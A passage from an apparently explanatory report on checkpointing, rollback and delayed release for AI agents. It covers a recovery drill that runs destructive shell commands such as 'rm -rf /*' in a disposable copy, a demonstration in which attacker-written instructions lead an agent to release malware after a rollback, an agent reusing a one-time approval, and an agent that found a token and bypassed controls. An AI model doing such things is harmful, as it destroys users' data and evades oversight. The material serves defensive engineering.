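The formula assumes that someone notices each failure immediately. Aupy and colleagues proved that slow detection doesn't change the best interval if detection delays are exponentially distributed and the system can keep unlimited checkpoints. Each delay wastes the same amount of time whatever the interval. But if the system keeps a fixed number of checkpoints, they don't reach as far back when the interval is shorter. Twenty checkpoints at four-minute intervals cover 80 minutes. To cover an eight-hour day, the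 controller would have to keep at least 120 checkpoints or save one about every 24 minutes.

Young's formula also treats failures as random events, like hardware faults. An agent's risk changes with each command, so a fixed timer can save the project just after a deletion instead of just before it. After each step, Belayer multiplies the chance of a failure by the time needed to redo the unsaved work, and takes a checkpoint if the result is greater than the delay the checkpoint would add. If there is a 0.5% chance of losing 400 seconds of work, the expected loss is two seconds, so a checkpoint that delays the agent by one second is worthwhile.

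Zhou and colleagues estimate this chance from past crashes. A controller for destructive commands could use the same calculation, with a higher estimate when the agent is about to run an unfamiliar script, although nobody has good figures for that risk. If a checkpoint takes only milliseconds, the calculation is hardly worth doing.

### A recovery drill

The only way to find out whether all this works together is to damage an environment on purpose. The drill needs a disposable copy with a virtual disk, no shared host directories and no credentials for live services. One E2B snapshot can start many identical sandboxes, so the operator can easily use a new copy for each command. The snapshot includes memory, so the operator should remove any loaded passwords and keys before taking it.

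Before each test, the operator starts a small server in the copy, records checksums of some important files and takes a checkpoint. The operator then changes one more file, so that the test also shows the loss of recent work, and runs one destructive command. The table lists one command for each class of damage described earlier, except firmware damage, which needs a physical machine.

| Class | Command in the copy | Signal that should reveal it |
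|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion | `rm -rf /*` | Failure to start a new shell |
| Raw write | `dd` to the virtual disk | Read errors or a failed restart |
| Permission changes | `chmod -R 000 /` | Failure to start a new shell |
| Removal of a core library | Delete the C library | Failure to start a new shell |
| Broken network settings | Shut down the network interface | Lost heartbeat, if it uses the network |
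| Exhaustion | A script that keeps starting copies of itself | Failure or time-out when starting a new shell |
| Killing the helper | `kill -9` on the helper | Lost heartbeat |
| Deleting history and snapshots | Delete `.git` and every checkpoint the agent can reach | A missing entry in the controller's list of checkpoints |

The operator shouldn't announce the damage to the monitoring system or repair anything from inside. The restore has to start from outside, ideally by someone who didn't set it up and has only the written instructions. For each command, the operator records:

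- which signal revealed the damage, and after how long
- whether the restore worked
- how long it took until a new shell opened and the server answered
- which files, programs and minutes of work were missing afterwards

An entry might record that a raw write was noticed after 40 seconds and restored in 25 seconds, with six minutes of edits lost and a manual start needed for the server. If nothing raised an alarm, the entry should record that as a failure even if the restore worked. Repeating one test after a delay longer than the checkpoints reach back would also show whether an older copy exists.

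One successful restore is weak evidence that the next will work. Cliff (2026), in *Unrecoverable sprites after checkpoint restore*, published a log of one sandbox that restored the same checkpoint 12 times in about 23 hours, each taking 13 to 47 seconds. The 13th attempt failed after 62 seconds, and the log contains no further activity from that sandbox. Cliff counted 15 such errors across 13 sandboxes in the 30 days of logs available, but didn't count total restores, so the failure rate is unknown. If one restore in 20 failed, 12 in a row would still succeed 54% of the time. An automated drill that restores a fresh copy every night, as Grigorev now does with his database, would reveal a fault like this much sooner than an annual test.

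## What does a rollback fail to undo?

A restore recovers only what the checkpoint contains, so it can work perfectly and still leave damage behind. Suppose Ana's agent is cleaning up her shop's customer data. At 10:00 an external controller takes a snapshot of the whole sandbox, including its memory. At 10:05 the agent deletes customer 4711 from a database that another company hosts, and at 10:10 it runs `rm -rf /*`. The controller restores the 10:00 snapshot, and within a minute the shell opens and Ana's files are back, but customer 4711 is still missing because the hosted database was not part of the snapshot.

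The rollback can't restore the hosted database, so better snapshots of the sandbox wouldn't have saved the record. The rollback also erases any note of the deletion that the agent kept inside the sandbox, so the external controller should keep its own copy of the agent's log.

### Damage that outlasts the restore

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for reversing a change exactly:

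- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is restoring it can already write it back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway's staff could access the surviving copy of its database. Messages fail the third condition. If an agent emails 400 customers that their orders are cancelled, Ana can apologize, but some of them will already have bought elsewhere.

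Leaked secrets also fail the third condition. If a command sends a password file to a stranger, the file hasn't changed, so a rollback has nothing to restore. Ana has to change the passwords, which prevents further use but doesn't reverse anything the stranger has already done. A later rollback can also restore the old passwords in the sandbox's settings, and programs there will then fail to log in.

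An agent can replace a deleted cloud server with one that has the same settings, but the new server will usually have a different identifier, and its disk will be empty unless someone kept a copy. If a command in the agent's container crashes a kernel shared with other users' containers, restoring the agent's container doesn't recover those users' unsaved work. On a physical machine, restoring the disk doesn't repair damaged firmware.

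Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers reading, and 115 of the other 203 in the highest, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 higher. The exact share of tools with irreversible effects is uncertain, but such tools are clearly common.

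Few agent systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### The output commit problem

Researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) uses the term "outside world" for everything that can't be rolled back with the computer. Its examples are a printer, which can't erase a character it has printed, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has paid out.

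A system that recovers from crashes must not contradict what it has already sent to the outside world. Before it sends anything, it must therefore ensure it can recover the state it is sending from. Strom and Yemini described this output commit problem in 1985. A cash machine, for example, has to save its record of a withdrawal before it pays out. Otherwise a crash could restore a state in which the customer still has the full balance. Saving first delays every output a little.

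This rule helps after a crash, when the operator wants the latest state, which includes everything the system has sent. It doesn't help with mistakes. After a mistaken deletion, Ana wants to go back to a time before the agent sent the request, and the rule exists to prevent that. She needs either a way to hold the request until someone has checked it or a second request that reverses the first.

Another traditional method restores a checkpoint and replays the program up to the crash. The program repeats the same steps because the system logged every unpredictable event, such as an incoming message. This method fails for agents if the replay calls the model again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding differences in the graphics processors can change a model's text even with random sampling turned off.

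### A state that never existed

In *Safe to Resume?* (August 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues model what an agent has in front of it after a rollback. In simplified notation, the result is:

X = (s_K, ρ, W)

Here s_K is the saved state of everything the checkpoint covers. The rest of the agent system, which may have kept running or started afresh, is in state ρ. W is the outside world at the moment of the rollback. In Ana's case, s_K is the sandbox at 10:00, ρ is the harness with its conversation up to 10:10, and W is the database without customer 4711. Each part may be correct on its own, but the three never existed together before the rollback.

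Wu, Li and colleagues identify five ways in which this causes trouble:

1. **Missing state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent relies on. For example, an agent checks a deployment file and notes that it is valid. After a crash, the note comes back from the checkpoint, but the file comes back from an old template that nobody has checked.
2. **Inconsistent state.** The checkpoint covers two things but restores them from different moments, such as a conversation from after a successful test and code from before the fix. (Files and process memory can disagree in the same way.)
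3. **A changed outside world.** A restored list of employees still includes someone who has since left, and the agent sends that person confidential documents.
4. **A different replay.** A test program picks its tests at random. The first run finds a defect, but the repeat after a rollback picks other tests and passes.
5. **A forgotten effect.** An agent creates a new access key at a cloud provider and crashes before noting it down. After the rollback it creates another, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it.

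One demonstration shows how a correct rollback can leave an agent with a security result that is no longer true. A user asks Hermes to remove malware from a project, check the result and prepare a release. Hermes saves a checkpoint before its first edit, while the malware is still in the project. The agent then removes the malware, runs a trusted scan, which passes, and records the result in its own record of the task. A later step fails because a file is missing, and the user rolls back to the checkpoint, which restores the malware.

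The malware is now back in the project. The passed scan is still in the agent's record, because Hermes restores the project's files but rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation. That scan checked files that no longer exist, but the agent continues from the failed step and releases the infected project without scanning it again. This happens even though the scanner made no mistake and nobody tampered with the checkpoint.

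In the demonstration, an attacker wrote some of the agent's instructions to cause this sequence, but an honest user could cause it by accident. A simple precaution is to repeat all checks after a rollback. Another is to store a checksum of the scanned files with the scan result and have the release step check that the current files match it.

### Failures in five systems

To measure how common these problems are, Wu, Li and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. Of the tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which includes work with databases and a simulated household. After each task, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the steps that followed it. The table gives the share of each system's 347 executions in which a problem appeared. LangGraph and CrewAI, which are toolkits for building agents,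 save the agent's progress and conversation but not its files.

| System | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed outside world | Different replay | Forgotten effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

E2B avoids the first two problems because it saves the files and memory of the whole virtual machine at the same moment. Hermes and Cline also save files, but they can restore them without the matching conversation, which explains their high rates of inconsistent state. E2B's snapshot can't prevent the other three problems, because they depend on the outside world or on what the model does next.

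The percentages include every mismatch involving anything that could change the task's outcome, so most of these cases aren't attacks or lost data. The researchers picked 30 of the confirmed problems and built an attack on each. All 30 attacks worked, but the attacker was again allowed to write some of the agent's instructions. The table is a poor basis for ranking the systems because they take checkpoints at different times.

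Forgotten effects, however, are probably more common in practice than in the table, because few of the benchmark tasks permanently change anything at an outside service. An agent that handles orders or cloud servers makes such changes all day.

### Repeating an action after a rollback

A restored agent that has no record of an action may repeat it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, run on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent made a payment and was then restored to its state just before the payment. The bank could detect duplicates by their reference number, but the agent made up a new number on the second attempt. All 10 trials with a restore ended with two payments, while none of the 10 without a restore did.

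Repeating a deletion is often harmless. Deleting customer 4711 a second time, for example, changes nothing. But an agent that repeats "delete the oldest backup" after a rollback deletes the next-oldest backup, which it was supposed to keep.

A rollback can also restore a permission that the agent has already used. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent used a one-time approval, and a restore then returned it to the moment before that use. If the server checked only that the approval was genuine, the agent could use it again, and did so in both attempts. A server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

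Changing the order in which the system acts and saves doesn't solve the problem. If it acts first and crashes before saving, it may repeat the action. If it first records the action as done and crashes before acting, the action may never happen. Wu, Li and colleagues built 96 small workflows with payments, messages and changes to cloud resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows, and saving first did so in 93.

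A reference number that stays the same on every attempt helps if the service uses it to reject duplicates. The harness, not the model, should create this number and store it where a rollback won't erase it. Zheng and colleagues also propose logging every irreversible action and having a second model compare new requests with the log after a restore. If a request repeated an earlier one, the agent would get the old response and the action wouldn't run again. If the request differed in something important, such as the recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They haven't built this system yet, and the second model could misjudge a request.

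### Compensating actions in Planarian

None of this brings customer 4711 back. That takes a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a safety check for agents' tool calls, traces the idea to a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. They split a long job into steps and gave each step a counterpart that reverses it. If the job fails partway, the system runs the counterparts of the completed steps in reverse order.

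Planarian, the system built by Guo and colleagues (September 2026), applies this to agents and combines it with ordinary checkpoints. Agents often reach remote services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect them to tools. Planarian puts a proxy between the harness and the service's MCP server. Suppose the agent sends this request:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4711`

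The proxy handles it in five steps:

1. It checks whether it can make the request reversible. If not, it rejects the request.
2. It copies the current row for customer 4711 to a separate table.
3. It carries out the deletion.
4. It records the keys of the rows that the request affected. If a request adds rows, Planarian needs these keys to remove them again.
5. It writes the reversal to an undo log.

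Steps 2 to 4 form a single database transaction, so the deletion can't take effect unless the copy succeeds.

To take a checkpoint, Planarian waits for running commands to finish and freezes the sandbox. It then saves the processes with CRIU and the files with ZFS, and records the current position in the sequence of remote requests. The checkpoint is valid only if every part succeeds. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, reverses all remote requests made since the checkpoint, and then restores the files and processes.

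The order of the reversals matters. Suppose the agent changes a price from 10 to 12 and then from 12 to 15. The undo log contains "set to 10" followed by "set to 12". Running the log backwards restores the original price of 10, while running it forwards would leave the price at 12.

Planarian doesn't rewind the agent's conversation. It gives the harness a notice of the rollback, a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. This should make mistakes like the one with the malware scan less likely, but the agent still has to draw the right conclusion from the notice.

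Guo and colleagues measured how much Planarian slows agents down by recording agent sessions and replaying them with and without it. Planarian made a checkpoint after every command or request. It added 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, and less than 3% for 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software. Saving everything at each checkpoint added 20% and 59%, respectively. For 50 database tasks, in which Planarian also reversed the remote changes, it added 3%. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but this had little effect on the total time because the agent spent most of it waiting for the model.

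### When no reversal exists

The low overhead applies only to changes that Planarian can reverse, and so far the prototype handles only SQL databases. Each new kind of service needs its own rules for what to save and how to restore it. An email service may have no way to unsend a message. Planarian refuses requests it can't reverse, which is safe but would stop an agent whose job is to send email.

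The request also has to go through the proxy. The PocketOS agent found an access token and contacted Railway's interface directly. If a sandbox allows such connections, Planarian has no record of the request and cannot reverse it. The operator has to keep credentials out of the sandbox or block its network access.

A rollback can also erase other people's changes. Suppose the agent changes a customer's phone number at 10:05, and at 10:07 a colleague corrects the address in the same row. A rollback at 10:12 that restores the old row would erase the correction. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses.

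Other people often change shared data after a checkpoint, so restoring it can erase their work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file and lost a colleague's later changes every time. The second restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, which protected the colleague's changes but left the agent's edit in place. The third merged the old text with the new. It kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person if they overlapped.

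A compensating action needs the old data to undo a deletion. Most cloud providers offer both "delete volume" and "create volume" requests for storage, but "create volume" returns an empty disk. If nobody copied the data before the deletion, no sequence of requests from the customer can restore it.

To make the deletion reversible, a proxy would have to do much more work than for a single row:

1. Stop programs from writing to the volume, so the copy doesn't miss their latest changes.
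2. Copy the data to a place that the deletion won't reach.
3. Check that the copy is complete.
4. Forward the deletion request.

To reverse the deletion, the proxy would create a new volume, copy the data back and connect the database to it. At 200 MB per second, copying a 200 GB volume takes about 17 minutes each way. The provider can reverse a deletion with far less work by keeping the old volume for a while, as Railway now does for 48 hours.

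The third step matters because a failed copy gives no protection. Waghmare and Sufi require their system to confirm the copy before the action goes ahead. If the system does not confirm it, it treats the action as if no copy existed.

The second step matters for Planarian too. Planarian saves the old row and deletes the original in a single transaction, so the saved row is presumably in the same database. The saved row remains after customer 4711 is deleted, but deleting the volume that holds the database would destroy it too.

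Even with a good copy, the reversal can fail, for example if the service is down or the agent's access has expired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail on long tasks, compares several such systems and concludes that they all still depend on how the provider handles an action after the agent sends it.

### Delayed release

It is safer to hold the request until someone or something has checked it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole task. The agent's file changes go to a separate copy of the workspace, much as in YoloFS, while emails, network requests and other outside actions wait in an outbox.

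When the agent has finished, Cordon examines all its actions together. It has recorded which results led to which actions, so it can find problems that aren't visible in any single step. For instance, an agent investigating a failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may contain the key. If the check passes, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the waiting actions. Otherwise it discards both, or asks the user about a particular action.

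In Ana's case, the request to delete customer 4711 would still have been in the outbox when the agent wrecked the sandbox. Cancelling the task would have removed the request, and the database would never have changed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, including some with mass deletions. Without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products prevented 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. In one task, the agent ran a cleanup command in a directory where it had permission to delete files. A sandbox would have allowed it, but Cordon cancelled the waiting deletions because there were more than its limit. The researchers designed these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably miss some harmful actions elsewhere. When every action was approved, the average task took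 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.55.

Cordon's outbox is also reasonably well protected from the agent. Commands run in a sandbox that can write only to a temporary copy of the workspace and has no network access by default, so a stray `rm` shouldn't reach the outbox and a command can't contact the cloud provider directly. Chen and colleagues warn that Cordon's guarantees don't cover tools whose effects it can't observe. Cordon blocks these tools or records that they have crossed the boundary.

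Delayed release works best for actions whose results the agent doesn't need straight away. A deletion or a farewell email can wait until the evening. But an agent that has to install software on a new server can't continue until the server exists. Such a task needs either a review halfway through or a rule that lets the agent create servers immediately and delays only deletions. Such a rule is often reasonable, since an unwanted server costs some money but is easy to remove.

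Delaying actions for human review helps only if the reviewer reads them. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved an obviously dangerous command. Reviewers may pay more attention to one list at the end of a task than to 50 separate prompts, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this with real users.

Once Cordon sends an action, it can't cancel it. If the system crashes at that moment, it may be unclear whether the action took place, and Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes another system for running agents that follows the same rule. That system marks the action as "unknown" and queries the provider about it if the provider supports this. Otherwise, a person has to check the remote service to see whether the action took place, for example whether customer 4711 still exists.
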